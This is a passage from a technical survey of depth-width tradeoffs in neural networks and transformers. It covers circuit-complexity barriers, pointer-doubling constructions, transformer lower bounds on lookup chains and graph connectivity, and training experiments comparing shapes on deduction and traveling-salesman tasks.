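In Safran's construction, the slope is moderate but the inputs are enormous. They all lie farther from the origin than 2 to the power c(k − 1)d³, for some constant c. With d = 100 and k = 10, that exponent is nine million times c, while ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers only go up to about 2¹²⁸. Rescaling the inputs to a normal range would make the slope exponential.

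Separations between depths 2 and 3 can avoid such extremes. In *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) found an exponential gap for a function whose slope, input distance and required accuracy are all constants, provided the depth-2 network's weights are at most exponentially large. Their inputs cluster around exponentially many points. This matters because Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) showed, in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, that when inputs are spread uniformly over a cube, a depth-2 network of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed average accuracy, even if its first layer has random weights. That width may still be very large, because the polynomial's degree grows with the square of the ratio of slope to permitted error. A ratio of 10 gives a degree on the order of 100.

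Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, explained why milder examples are so hard to find at greater depths. They studied functions with moderate values whose inputs are mostly moderate in size and do not crowd into tiny regions. For these functions, they can rebuild a ReLU network with its numbers in binary, so that nearly all its layers form a threshold circuit. Each gate in such a circuit outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If someone proved that polynomial-width networks of depth k, where k is at least 4, cannot do everything that those of some larger fixed depth can, it would follow that threshold circuits of depth k − 2 are also weaker than deeper ones.

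Complexity theorists have been trying to prove such statements for decades. With k = 4 or 5, the result would settle open problems about threshold circuits of depth 2 or 3. For k ≥ 6, the natural-proofs barrier is a further obstacle. Razborov and Rudich showed in 1997 that most known techniques for proving circuits too weak would also yield an efficient test for distinguishing random functions from pseudorandom ones, which only look random. Cryptography depends on no such test existing, and threshold circuits of depth 4 can already compute functions that researchers believe to be pseudorandom. Safran's theorem avoids these barriers only because its inputs are so far from the origin. The lack of milder examples is therefore only weak evidence that shallow networks can handle ordinary functions, since the proof techniques might fail whether or not they can.

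### Whether training finds the deep solution

A depth separation guarantees that a good deep network exists, but training might not find it. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?*, examined this with fractals, shapes made of smaller copies of themselves. The network has to decide whether a point belongs to a fractal in which each level replaces every part of the shape with r smaller copies. A deep network folds the r copies onto one another, one level at a time. A network with s times fewer layers has to separate rˢ copies at once, and its width grows accordingly. For a two-dimensional fractal with four copies and five levels, their construction has width 40 at depth 11 and width 10,240 at depth 4.

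Whether training succeeds depends on where the points outside the fractal lie. If many are in the large gaps, a shallow network can classify those correctly, and a deep network can begin by learning to do the same. If they are all in the smallest gaps, a shallow network does little better than guessing. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved for one family of fractals that gradient-based training of a deep network then fails too. At the start of training, the neurons' switching points almost always fall outside the tiny intervals that matter, so small changes to the weights do not reduce the error. For a network of depth 10 and width 100 and a fractal with 38 levels, the average gradient at the start has at least a 90% chance of being exactly zero.

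They also trained networks on 50,000 points from a five-level fractal. When they spread the outside points evenly over the levels, deeper networks did better, and a sufficiently wide network of depth 5 made almost no errors. Accuracy dropped sharply as they moved more of these points into the finest gaps. The same happened with most of the other fractals they tried, but not with the Sierpinski triangle when the network was wide enough.

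Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjecture that gradient-based training fails, at any depth, on functions for which shallow networks are barely better than chance. Hsu and colleagues describe a later theorem that supports this, under assumptions about starting weights, network size and the number of training steps. If the conjecture is right, the strongest depth separations are irrelevant to networks trained this way. Depth could still improve accuracy on functions that a shallow network gets partly right.

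*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) contains the first proof that a deep network can efficiently learn functions that constant-depth networks cannot approximate. The functions are hierarchical, and the deep network learns each level's features from those of the level below. The proof assumes that the shallow network has limited weights and that the deep one is trained layer by layer with a special procedure. It does not refute the conjecture, because a network that cannot approximate a function well may still do better than chance. Such theorems remain rare. According to *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026), most work on depth separation compares what two-layer and three-layer networks can approximate.

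### Hard functions and search problems

None of these hard functions involves generating candidates, scoring them and selecting one. The sawtooth repeats a single operation. Computing Krishnan and Mossel's product is more like following one known plan, because the input bits already specify every choice. The fractals come closest to a search tree. They have r branches at each level, so handling s levels at once means handling rˢ branches, as when a planner follows every route. But a point's position determines which branch it belongs to, so the network never has to compare branches.

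Search involves selecting the best of several scores, which amounts to finding the maximum of d numbers. A network can do this in about log₂ d rounds of pairwise comparisons. According to Safran, a depth-2 network of any width cannot compute the exact maximum of even three numbers. Depth 3 is enough for up to ten numbers, but nobody knows whether it is enough for eleven. For an approximate maximum, Safran and colleagues note that the proven advantage of depth 3 over depth 2 is only polynomial. Selection is therefore unlikely to be the part of search that requires enormous width.

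The harder part is working out where long sequences of moves lead, and the circuit barriers apply again here. A planner's output is usually a discrete choice, such as which door to open. Krishnan and Mossel show that their kind of theorem would be much harder to prove for yes-or-no outputs and weights of limited precision. Proving that some explicit function of this type needs a number of layers that grows with input size, at polynomial width, would place that function outside TC0, and finding such a proof is a long-standing open problem. For discrete planning decisions, the argument that shallow networks need more than polynomial width still depends on conjectures such as P ≠ NC.

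## Proofs about transformers: what extra width buys at a fixed number of layers

Unlike a feedforward network, a transformer can spread its work over many token positions. Several proofs show how many layers this saves and how wide the transformer has to be. They seem to conflict at first, because some show that the number of layers must grow with the problem, while another shows that two layers are enough for a problem of the same kind at any size.

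### Polynomial width stays in TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, fixed the number of layers and let the width grow as any fixed power of the input length n, through longer vectors or more padding tokens. They proved that every problem such a transformer can solve lies in TC0, the class of problems solvable by constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with majority gates. Even widening the vectors from n numbers to n¹⁰ keeps the transformer within TC0.

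A layer's arithmetic consists of products, exponentials and large sums of numbers with limited precision. Majority gates can compute each of these in a fixed number of stages, even when a sum has n¹⁰ terms. If one layer takes c stages, L layers take cL. Widening the layers adds gates to each stage without adding stages.

TC0 still includes a good deal of search. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* proves that padded transformers of fixed depth can solve every problem in the class by brute force. To determine whether a list of n items contains three that together satisfy some condition, the transformer uses n³ padding tokens, one for each way of picking three items. It checks one triple at each token, and an attention head then averages over all the tokens to detect whether any check succeeded. Conditions with nested clauses ("for every item there is another such that...")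 require more layers, but more tokens only if they involve more items at once.

A padded transformer can search through all combinations of a fixed number of items without extra layers, but the number of tokens it needs grows exponentially with the size of the combinations. With 100 items, searching all triples takes a million tokens, and searching all groups of ten takes 10²⁰. The work done by a planner that tries every plan grows exponentially in the same way.

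Svete and colleagues proved that, with this much padding, a transformer with vectors of constant length can solve the same class of problems as one with vectors of polynomial length, provided that the precision of each number grows with log n. If the precision stays fixed, the transformer can solve only problems in AC0, the class for constant-depth circuits without majority gates, which cannot decide whether most of their input bits are 1. Each position also needs about log₂ n bits to tell it apart from the others, or 20 bits for a million tokens. These results do not distinguish between n² and n³ tokens, a difference that would matter a great deal in practice.

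None of these theorems relies on a conjecture. But concluding that a problem in P is too hard for such transformers does require one, because nobody has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. Complexity theorists believe that some do, and a standard example is graph connectivity, the question of whether a graph has a path from one given node to another.

### Who builds the wider network

If width depends on input length, each length has its own network, and the theory has to specify how to construct them all, a requirement called uniformity. Svete and colleagues illustrate the need for it with the task of deciding, given a row of N ones, whether the Nth program on a numbered list of all programs ever halts. No program can do this for every N. But the answer depends only on N, so without uniformity, the network for each length could have the right answer built in, and together the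 networks would solve the task for every N.

Theorists avoid this by requiring that one simple procedure can build every network in the family. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem requires that a program whose working memory grows only with log n can compute the weights.

Training can store the results of a long serial computation in the weights, so it is not such a procedure. Without that requirement, a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width still corresponds to a threshold circuit of constant depth and polynomial size, but the circuit's gates can be chosen by any means. Showing that trained networks of this kind cannot solve connectivity therefore requires the stronger conjecture that even these circuits cannot solve it. Most complexity theorists expect that conjecture to hold too.

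### A few more layers, much larger graphs

Transformers can exceed the TC0 limit with a small amount of extra depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve connectivity on any graph of n nodes if its number of layers grows with log n.

The construction is path doubling spread over token positions. One group of n² positions holds the table of connected pairs, and another n³ padding tokens stand for all combinations of start, midpoint and end. Each doubling takes two layers, one to check the combinations and one to update the table. Another 18 layers do the preparation, mostly working out which combination each position stands for, and read off the answer. The total is

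layers = 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18

where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Layers | Largest graph | Padding tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 nodes | 512 |
| 32 | 128 nodes | 2.1 million |
| 40 | 2,048 nodes | 8.6 billion |
| 80 | 2.1 billion nodes | 10²⁸ |

The table shows that a result about unlimited inputs may have little bearing on a particular model. The TC0 limit applies to a single depth that has to work for graphs of every size. For graphs up to any given size, a fixed number of layers is enough, and that number grows slowly with the size. With this construction, a model with 32 layers and room for a million tokens would run out of positions before it ran out of layers. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that current models are too shallow to find routes in graphs of about a hundred nodes, although it does not show that training would give them the right weights.

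Following a single given plan takes less computation. Suppose a network's weights encode a maze with a fixed number of rooms, and its input is a list of n moves. Finding the final room is a case of recognizing a regular language, a task in which each symbol updates a state that can take finitely many values. Merrill and Sabharwal show that 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough, with no padding. By this bound, 32 layers are enough for 64 moves, and 80 layers are enough for about 262,000.

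### Following pointers

The connectivity construction uses an enormous number of positions. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a simpler chain that needs no padding and only very narrow vectors. The input is a string of letters such as

b a e b c a b e b d e a

The task is to start at the last letter of a string and find the letter reached after k hops. Each hop finds the previous occurrence of the current letter and moves to the letter right after it. For example, if the last letter is a and the previous a is followed by b, the first hop leads to that b. If the b before that one is followed by c, the second hop leads to c. Each hop depends on the one before, so the task seems to require k steps.

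A transformer can follow k hops in ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, with the logarithm rounded down. First, every position finds where its own hop leads. In the next layer, every position attends to that place and copies the pointer stored there, which gives it a pointer two hops long. Copying a two-hop pointer from two hops away gives four hops, and so on. Sixteen hops take six layers, a thousand take 11 and a million take 21, all with one attention head and vectors whose length does not depend on k. So few layers are enough because all positions compute their own pointers in parallel, although the final answer uses only a few of them.

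Transformers can learn this method through training. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers and 500,000 to 5 million parameters on strings of 100 letters, with up to 16 hops. Models with four layers handled about four hops, those with five handled eight, and those with six handled 16. Their attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the construction. The relationship between layers and hops was the same in wider models.

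To find out whether more width could reduce the number of layers further, Sanford and colleagues compared transformers with a network of machines that have limited memory. In each round, every machine can do any computation on the data in its memory, then send and receive only as much data as that memory can hold. They proved that such a network can simulate a transformer whose width is well below its input length, using a number of rounds proportional to the number of layers.

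The lower bound then depends on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture is that machines whose memory grows as N raised to some power below 1 need a number of rounds proportional to log N to distinguish one ring of N nodes from two separate rings of N/2 nodes. Every small neighborhood looks the same in both graphs.

If the conjecture is true, pointer doubling is nearly optimal. For chains of length k up to about the square root of the input length, a transformer needs a number of layers proportional to log k unless its vector length times its number of heads comes close to k. Widening the vectors from a constant to, say, k^0.9 would therefore save at most a constant factor in layers. The bound doesn't apply to wider models, which explains the apparent conflict with the two-layer result.

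### One layer for each table

Other bounds need no conjecture at all. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* considers the smallest possible chain, in which the prompt contains two tables and the task is to look up a value in one and then look up the result in the other. The 2024 paper proves that a single attention layer with H heads, embedding dimension d and p bits per number cannot always do this if

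H(d + 1)p < n log n

where n is the number of entries in each table. A table contains n log n bits of information. A single layer has to summarize it in H(d + 1)p bits before it has the result of the first look-up, so some different tables produce the same summary. A layer with half the necessary capacity gives a wrong answer at least a sixth of the time, averaged over all tables and queries. For tables with 100,000 entries and 16-bit numbers, H(d + 1) has to be at least about 104,000.

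Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this kind of result to any constant number of layers. Their task is a chain of L tables in which every look-up after the first also needs a key. With three tables, it is

i₁ = z₁(i₀), i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂)

where i₀ is the starting value, z₁ to z₃ are the tables and w₁ and w₂ are the keys. The prompt gives the third table first, then the second, the first and the starting value. The keys come last, in a single token.

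Pointer doubling doesn't work with this order. In the letter task, a position can copy a later part of the chain in advance because that part is already fully specified. Here the second half of the chain depends on keys at the end of the prompt. In a decoder, the type of transformer behind nearly all leading language models, a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the tables' positions can't see those keys and would have to prepare an answer for every possible key. Each table is so much larger than the one used before it that these positions don't have room for all the answers, so the last token has to make the look-ups itself.

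Chen and colleagues proved that a decoder with L layers cannot solve the task if

Hdp ≤ n^(1/2⁴ᴸ)

where d is now the size of each head, so that Hd is the length of the stream vectors, and n is the length of the prompt. A decoder with L + 1 layers can solve it with a number of parameters that grows only as a power of log n. One missing layer therefore raises the necessary width from a power of log n to a power of n, which is exponentially larger.

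The proof treats each table as a player that sends short messages to the players after it, with one round per layer. It keeps track of a large set of possible tables that have produced identical messages so far. After L rounds, at least two versions of the final table remain that require different answers but have sent the last token the same messages. The output at the last token is the same for both versions, so it must be wrong for one of them.

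The MLPs in this theorem can compute any function, and the definition covers mixture-of-experts layers, so adding experts or neurons without lengthening the vectors cannot make up for the missing layer. This is the clearest proof that some kinds of width cannot replace depth on a particular task, however much is added.

The bound is far too weak to matter at real sizes, though. The exponent is 1/16 for one layer, 1/256 for two and 1/4,096 for three. With two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, the theorem rules out only models for which Hdp is at most about 1.06. For vectors of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, Hdp is 2¹⁶, so the theorem would apply to a two-layer model only if the prompt had at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens. The task may require much greater width than the bound, but nobody has shown this.

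The result also depends on the direction of attention. An encoder, in which every position can attend to every other, needs only about log L layers because the tables' positions can attend to the keys. Padding can give a decoder the same advantage. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* shows that a decoder with ℓn padding tokens can reproduce an encoder with ℓ layers. The tokens form blocks of n, and each block attends to all of the previous one. Padding after the keys should therefore reduce the L + 1 layers to some multiple of log L for long chains. The theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a prompt that ends with the keys. If so, extra positions can replace layers on this task, even though extra experts cannot.

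No such bound has yet been proved for simpler chains or more general models. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that Chen and colleagues' task is more complicated than an ordinary chain of look-ups, for which a comparable bound remained open. According to *Indexing* (2026), it is also open whether any such bound holds for multi-layer transformers with unlimited numerical precision.

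### Two attention layers and one very capable MLP

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs for Transformers on Graph Tasks* (Yehudai, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer with two attention layers can tell one ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2 nodes if the length of its vectors grows in proportion to n. This result seems to contradict the need for logarithmic depth.

In their setting, each token represents one node and starts as a row of n zeros and ones that marks the node's neighbors. The construction has four steps:

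1. The first attention layer does nothing. The MLP after it finds the numbers of the node's two neighbors, i and j, by computing i + j and i² + j², which together determine the pair.
2. The same MLP writes the node's own number and those of its neighbors into three slots reserved for that node in a vector of 3n numbers. All the other slots stay at zero.
3. The second attention layer averages the vectors of all the tokens and multiplies the result by n. Since no two nodes use the same slots, the sum is a complete list of the graph's connections, and every token now has a copy.
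4. The final MLP takes this list and works out whether the graph is connected.

For 1,000 nodes, the vectors hold 3,000 numbers, which is less than the width of many language models. A graph with many connections per node does not fit into so little space. For such graphs, Yehudai and colleagues sketch a method that compresses each row with a random projection and keeps just enough information to decide connectivity with high probability. The compressed rows have a total size on the order of n(log n)³.

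This does not formally contradict the lower bound of Sanford and colleagues, which applies only when the width is well below the input size. They note that once a vector can hold the entire input, their model of a transformer no longer needs depth, because the output MLP can compute any function. In the comparison with networked machines, this is like giving one machine enough memory for the whole graph. That machine then needs no further messages, and the conjecture concerns only the number of message rounds.

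The serial work has moved into the final MLP. Yehudai and colleagues assume that an MLP can compute an arbitrary function of its token. They say its size need only be polynomial in n, but they do not limit the number of hidden layers, and each MLP in a standard transformer has only one. If the final MLP joined stretches of the ring by path doubling, it would need about ten rounds for 1,000 nodes, with at least one hidden layer in each. Spread over ordinary transformer layers, these rounds would take about as much depth as following pointers across the tokens, which takes 11 layers for 1,000 hops.

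A much shallower MLP probably can't do the same job for graphs in general. A polynomially wide MLP with a constant number of hidden layers and limited-precision numbers is a constant-depth threshold circuit. If connectivity is outside TC0 even when the circuit for each graph size can be chosen freely, no such MLP can solve it for graphs of every size. So although linear width lets the model avoid communication between tokens, the model probably still needs dependent steps.

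*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies a simplified transformer with no MLPs. Its vectors are longer than those in the two-ring construction, with 2ᴸ⁺¹n numbers after L layers. If its weights are not negative, it can solve connectivity for all graphs in which connected nodes are at most 3ᴸ moves apart, but not for all graphs with longer distances. Each attention layer can triple the distance because it combines three copies of the paths found so far. With 100 nodes and three layers, the vectors have 1,600 numbers, more than enough to hold a list of 100 nodes and their neighbors, but the model still fails on some graph with a shortest path of 28 moves. Without an MLP to do the serial work, the extra width does not remove the limit set by depth.

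### When information is the bottleneck

On other tasks, width matters because a narrow transformer cannot move enough information between tokens. In a directed graph, a connection leads from one node to another but not necessarily back. Yehudai and colleagues considered the task of finding two nodes that each have a connection to the other. This only requires comparing each possible connection with its reverse, so it involves no chain of steps.

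They proved that a transformer whose tokens are rows of the connection table needs

m × p × H × L ≥ c × n

where m is the vector length, p the number of bits per number, H the number of heads, L the number of layers and c some constant. For the proof, they split the nodes into two halves. One person knows the connections in one direction between the halves, and another knows those in the opposite direction. To find a matching pair, the two must exchange on the order of n² bits in the worst case. Simulating one layer of the transformer takes on the order of nmpH bits of messages, so L layers have to satisfy the inequality.

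For this task, doubling the number of layers can at best halve the necessary width. If the width is only the square root of n, the transformer needs roughly the square root of n layers, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is 1,000 layers for a million nodes. At any practical depth, the width therefore has to grow almost in proportion to n. This bound depends on the input format and on the graph having many connections, but not on a conjecture. If no node has more than d connections, a single layer with a width on the order of d log n is enough, so a maze with three doors per room would need very little width.

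Some graph problems need still more width. To count how often a given pattern of k nodes occurs, Yehudai and colleagues use a constant number of layers and a width on the order of n^(2 − 1/k). For triangles in a graph of 1,000 nodes, the width is about 100,000 numbers, ignoring constants. The transformer divides the nodes into groups and gives each token one combination of groups, and its MLP counts the patterns in that combination. The MLP's computing time still grows exponentially with k.

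If the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is true, checking whether a set of path fragments forms a single tour that uses every connection exactly once requires either nearly n² numbers per vector or logarithmic depth. With n² numbers, one token can hold any graph, and an unrestricted MLP can then solve any problem about it.

### The same parameters in different shapes

Yehudai and colleagues also trained transformers to see whether wide, shallow models do as well as narrow, deep ones. They gave each model about 100,000 parameters and tried five shapes:

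| Layers | Vector length |
|---|---|
| 1 | 125 |
| 2 | 89 |
| 4 | 63 |
| 8 | 45 |
| 10 | 40 |

Each model trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on graphs with 50 or 100 nodes. The tasks were to decide whether a graph is connected and to count its triangles and its rings of four nodes. Averaged over three runs, training loss and test performance were similar for all five shapes. The shallow models were much faster to train and run, because graphics processors can do the work within a layer in parallel but must process the layers in order.

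A separate test used one-layer models, graphs of 50 to 400 nodes, and vector widths of 100 to 800 numbers. The smallest width at which a model could fit the counts of four-node rings rose roughly in proportion to the number of nodes, as the paper's theory suggests.

The comparison of shapes is weak evidence that width replaced serial steps in deciding connectivity. The two-ring construction would need 300 numbers per vector for 100 nodes, but the widest model had 125. The models could also have used a shortcut in the training data. In one family of random graphs, for example, any two nodes were more likely to be linked in the connected graphs than in the disconnected ones, so a model could do well just by estimating how dense a graph was, which takes very little depth.

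Ye and colleagues found that transformers learn such shortcuts. They trained two-layer models on random graphs of 20 nodes, and the models were almost perfect on new graphs from the same source. But on graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes, the models almost never got the complete pattern of connections right. The longest path in these chains is nine moves, which two attention layers can cover in principle. Adding layers and searching extensively for better training settings did not help. For the models to learn a method that also worked on the chains, the training data had to leave out graphs with paths too long for the models' number of layers.

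## Training experiments: layers, width and experts compared on reasoning tasks

Several research groups have trained transformers of different shapes to test how well width makes up for missing layers. In Yehudai and colleagues' comparison, five shapes did about equally well on graph tasks, but the models may have used shortcuts instead of following paths. In most other experiments, deeper models did better, by amounts that varied greatly with the task.

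### Early comparisons

*The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models* (Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues, 2023) compares models with different numbers of layers in three size groups of 41, 134 and 374 million parameters. To add layers without changing a model's total size, the researchers removed neurons from the feedforward blocks and left the vectors and attention heads unchanged. They trained each model on about 131 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned it on four tasks that require new combinations of familiar words and structures. In one task, the model translates sentences into logical formulas and has to handle a noun as an object after seeing it only as a subject.

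Petty and colleagues found that deeper models generalized better than shallower ones, even when compared at a stage of training where they predicted text no better. But on three of the four tasks, accuracy stopped improving somewhere between two and six layers, whatever the model's size. Extra layers helped mainly with familiar words in new roles. Even deep models in the largest group failed on unfamiliar structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training. Nested clauses were the closest thing tested to a chain of dependent steps, and the models apparently did not learn a general procedure for them even when the layers were available.

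*Physics of Language Models* (2024) found a stronger effect on artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, such as the numbers of backpacks in several classrooms, and the model has to calculate one of them. A model with 16 layers and vectors of 576 numbers solved longer problems than one with 4 layers and vectors of 1,920 numbers, although the 4-layer model was about twice as large. Depth mattered even though the models wrote out their solutions. A likely reason is that before a model writes the first line, it has to work out which quantities the answer depends on, by tracing a chain of definitions without writing down intermediate steps.

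### Deducing conclusions from rules

In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) gave each model a list of facts and rules and asked whether a certain conclusion follows. The model had to answer in one forward pass, without writing any intermediate steps. For example, given the fact A and the rules "A implies B" and "A and B imply C", one round of deduction yields B and a second yields C. The training problems took up to six rounds and involved up to 30 propositions.

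Vompa and Tammet trained models with three depths and three vector lengths, all with four attention heads. The table shows the models' accuracy on problems that take six rounds, averaged over three training runs. Guessing would give 50%.

| Layers | One premise per rule: 128 / 256 / 512 numbers per vector | Three premises per rule: 128 / 256 / 512 numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% / 85% / 73% | 58% / 59% / 53% |
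| 4 | 88% / 92% / 92% | 60% / 60% / 67% |
| 8 | 95% / 95% / 96% | 78% / 81% / 83% |

The 2-layer model with the longest vectors has roughly four times as many parameters in its layers as the 8-layer model with the shortest, but it does much worse. Unstable training may explain part of the difference, since the 2-layer model's results varied widely between runs.

On problems of five and six rounds, only the 4-layer models improved significantly with width. Vompa and Tammet explain this by distinguishing two ways to solve the problems. A model can apply the rules one round at a time, which takes at least six layers for six rounds. It can also merge rules, such as combining "A implies B" and "B implies C" into "A implies C". Merging doubles the number of steps covered with each layer, as in pointer doubling, but the number of possible merged rules can grow exponentially when rules have several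 premises. An 8-layer model gains little from width because it has enough layers to go round by round. A 4-layer model has to merge rules, so it needs the extra width to hold more intermediate results.

Even for the 4-layer models, extra width made up for only some of the missing depth. Quadrupling the vector length recovered four points of the seven-percentage-point gap between the 4-layer and 8-layer models when rules had one premise, and seven points of the 18-point gap when rules had three.

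In a second comparison, Vompa and Tammet started with an 8-layer, four-head model and added either layers or heads, keeping parameter counts similar across the two series. They tested these models on problems structured differently from the training problems.

| Model | Up to 6 rounds | 7 to 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 4 heads | 85.7% | 62.7% |
| 8 layers, 6 heads | 92.9% | 60.5% |
| 8 layers, 16 heads | 90.6% | 63.0% |
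| 16 layers, 4 heads | 96.6% | 60.3% |
| 32 layers, 4 heads | 99.6% | 72.0% |
| 128 layers, 4 heads | 100.0% | 93.2% |
| 8 layers, 4 heads, with written reasoning | 97.4% | 87.1% |

Extra heads helped with chains of the lengths seen in training but not with longer ones. Extra layers eventually helped with both, although 16 layers were no better than eight on the longer chains.

On these problems, the models needed 48 layers to stay within one percentage point of written reasoning at every length up to six rounds. Vompa and Tammet do not have a full explanation, but they suspect that the trained models mix the two methods. A trained model may therefore need far more layers than a construction that needs only one per round.

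The models in both tables had no feedforward blocks, so the extra width went entirely into attention. When Vompa and Tammet added feedforward blocks to an 8-layer model with the same training methods, accuracy on problems of up to six rounds rose from 85% to 89%. Across a wider range of training set-ups, the blocks gave no consistent benefit.

### Planning a tour of 100 cities

The clearest measurements of how much width helps come from a planning task. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers*, trained transformers on the traveling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. The model builds the tour one city at a time, choosing each city in a single forward pass. A good choice depends on how the rest of the tour can go, which the model has to judge without writing out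 any intermediate reasoning.

The researchers trained 12 models, ranging from 1.3 million to 144 million parameters, with different combinations of depth and vector length. Each model trained for 60,000 steps on about 60 million random 100-city problems, learning from optimal tours found by a conventional solver. The table shows how much longer the models' tours were, on average, than those of a strong conventional solver on 10,000 new problems.

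| Layers | Vectors of 128 | Vectors of 256 | Vectors of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.464% | 0.264% | 0.190% |
| 12 | 0.225% | 0.115% | 0.083% |
| 24 | 0.106% | 0.075% | 0.052% |
| 42 | 0.070% | 0.052% | 0.035% |

Luo and colleagues fitted these results with a power law in which the excess length is proportional to

N^(−α)

where N is the number of parameters. Adding layers gave values of α between 0.98 and 1.05, so doubling the parameters this way roughly halves the excess. Lengthening the vectors gave values between 0.24 and 0.40, which means that doubling the parameters leaves 76% to 85% of the excess. The depth exponents describe the shallower models best. Measured from six layers to 42, the average exponents are somewhat lower, from about 0.84 to 0.98.

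These exponents understate the effect of each increase in vector length, because doubling the number of layers doubles the parameters, while doubling the vector length quadruples them. The table allows a more direct comparison. Starting from six layers and vectors of length 128, doubling the number of layers reduces the excess from 0.464% to 0.225%, doubling the vector length reduces it to 0.264%, and quadrupling the vector length reduces it to 0.190%. Starting from 12 layers, the same three changes give 0.106%, 0.115% and 0.083%. By interpolation, a model with half as many layers should match the deeper one if its vectors are about 2.4 to 2.8 times as long, which requires about three to four times as many parameters.

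This takes a lot of extra width, but far less than the exact sawtooth computation, where halving the number of layers roughly squares the required width. A vector length of 128, for example, would become 16,384. The difference may be partly because a tour can be slightly too long and still count as a good answer, so a shallow model can estimate the consequences of a choice instead of working them out. The training data may also help, since the optimal tours contain the results of long serial searches.

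Deeper networks also did better when Luo and colleagues held the number of parameters at about 1.3 million. They tested three network shapes on tours of 100 cities and, without further training, on tours of 1,000.

| Layers | Vector length | Excess with 100 cities | Excess with 1,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 0.464% | 2.172% |
| 24 | 64 | 0.297% | 1.259% |
| 96 | 32 | 0.184% | 0.991% |

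In another test, they gave each model about 12 minutes for 1,000 problems and let it use beam search, in which software outside the network keeps several partial tours at once and extends the most promising ones. In that time, a 6-layer model with vectors of 128 could keep 32 partial tours and had an excess of 0.0127%, while one with vectors of 512 could keep only eight and had an excess of 0.0138%. Following more tours with a narrow network was therefore as good as following fewer with a wide one. Models with vectors of 128 did best with 24 layers (0.0044%), followed by 42 layers (0.0056%). With two to three hours, the 42-layer model came out ahead, at 0.0001%.

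### How many branches and how many steps

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, separately measured how width affects the number of chains and their length. Their task has B branches, each a chain of D symbols in which every symbol leads to the next. The model is given two symbols and must decide whether the first leads to the second. The researchers used a transformer with one layer and one attention head, and increased its width H, the length of its vectors. Some models answered directly, while others first listed the symbols in the second symbol's branch. The table shows how the largest D and B that a model could accurately learn grew with H.

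| Answer | Steps per branch | Number of branches |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | in proportion to H | in proportion to H² |
| After a written list | in proportion to √H | in proportion to H² |

Doubling the vector length therefore let a model that answered directly handle branches twice as long, or four times as many branches. A model that wrote out lists could handle branches only about 1.4 times as long. Tong and colleagues attribute the slower growth to the length of the list, which makes it harder for the model to pick out the relevant symbol.

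These results are better evidence of how much a wide layer can memorize than of how many steps it can perform. One sufficiently wide layer seems able to replace any number of steps here, but whenever the correct answer was no, the two symbols came from different branches. A model could therefore answer correctly by knowing which branch each symbol belonged to, without following the branch. The branches also stayed the same throughout training, so the weights could store the answers.

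The models' results on new pairs support this reading. Tong and colleagues trained the models only on pairs of symbols up to a certain distance apart, then tested them on more distant pairs. When models answered directly, their accuracy fell roughly in proportion to 1/B² as the number of branches, B, grew. Models that wrote out the branch generalized equally well with many branches or few.

In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned pretrained language models to judge statements in propositional logic. On a set of statements with very long proofs, models that answered directly beat those that wrote proofs by up to 50 percentage points, largely because many of the written proofs never finished. So a network does not always need many serial steps to correctly judge a statement with a long proof. This experiment did not vary depth and width separately.

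### Running the same layers again

Adding a layer normally adds parameters as well as another serial stage. In *The 4th Dimension for Scaling Model Size*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by running a model's existing layers more than once, which they call virtual logical depth. They trained models on 500,000 arithmetic problems with up to 15 operations each, like those used in *Physics of Language Models*, and tested them on 500 new problems with exactly 15 operations. Every layer had the same number of parameters, about 12.5 million.

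| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 50 million | 46.3% |
| 4 layers, repeated | 50 million | 62.05% |
| 12 layers | 150 million | 61.15% |

The test had only 500 problems, so the two higher scores are practically equal, and the repeated model matched one with three times as many parameters. Its exact depth is unclear because the paper lists 12 layers but describes a set-up that implies eight. Repetition did not always help. In one case, a model with an effective depth of 32 did worse than one with a depth of 16.

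Zhu and colleagues also trained models to memorize long sequences of random numbers. Models with more parameters memorized more, but repeating the layers made almost no difference. Repetition therefore helped models solve multi-step problems without giving them more room for stored facts. But it also increased computation, and Zhu and colleagues did not give a wider model the same extra computation, so the experiment does not show that width would have failed. The models also wrote out their solutions, so the scores reflect more than a single forward pass.

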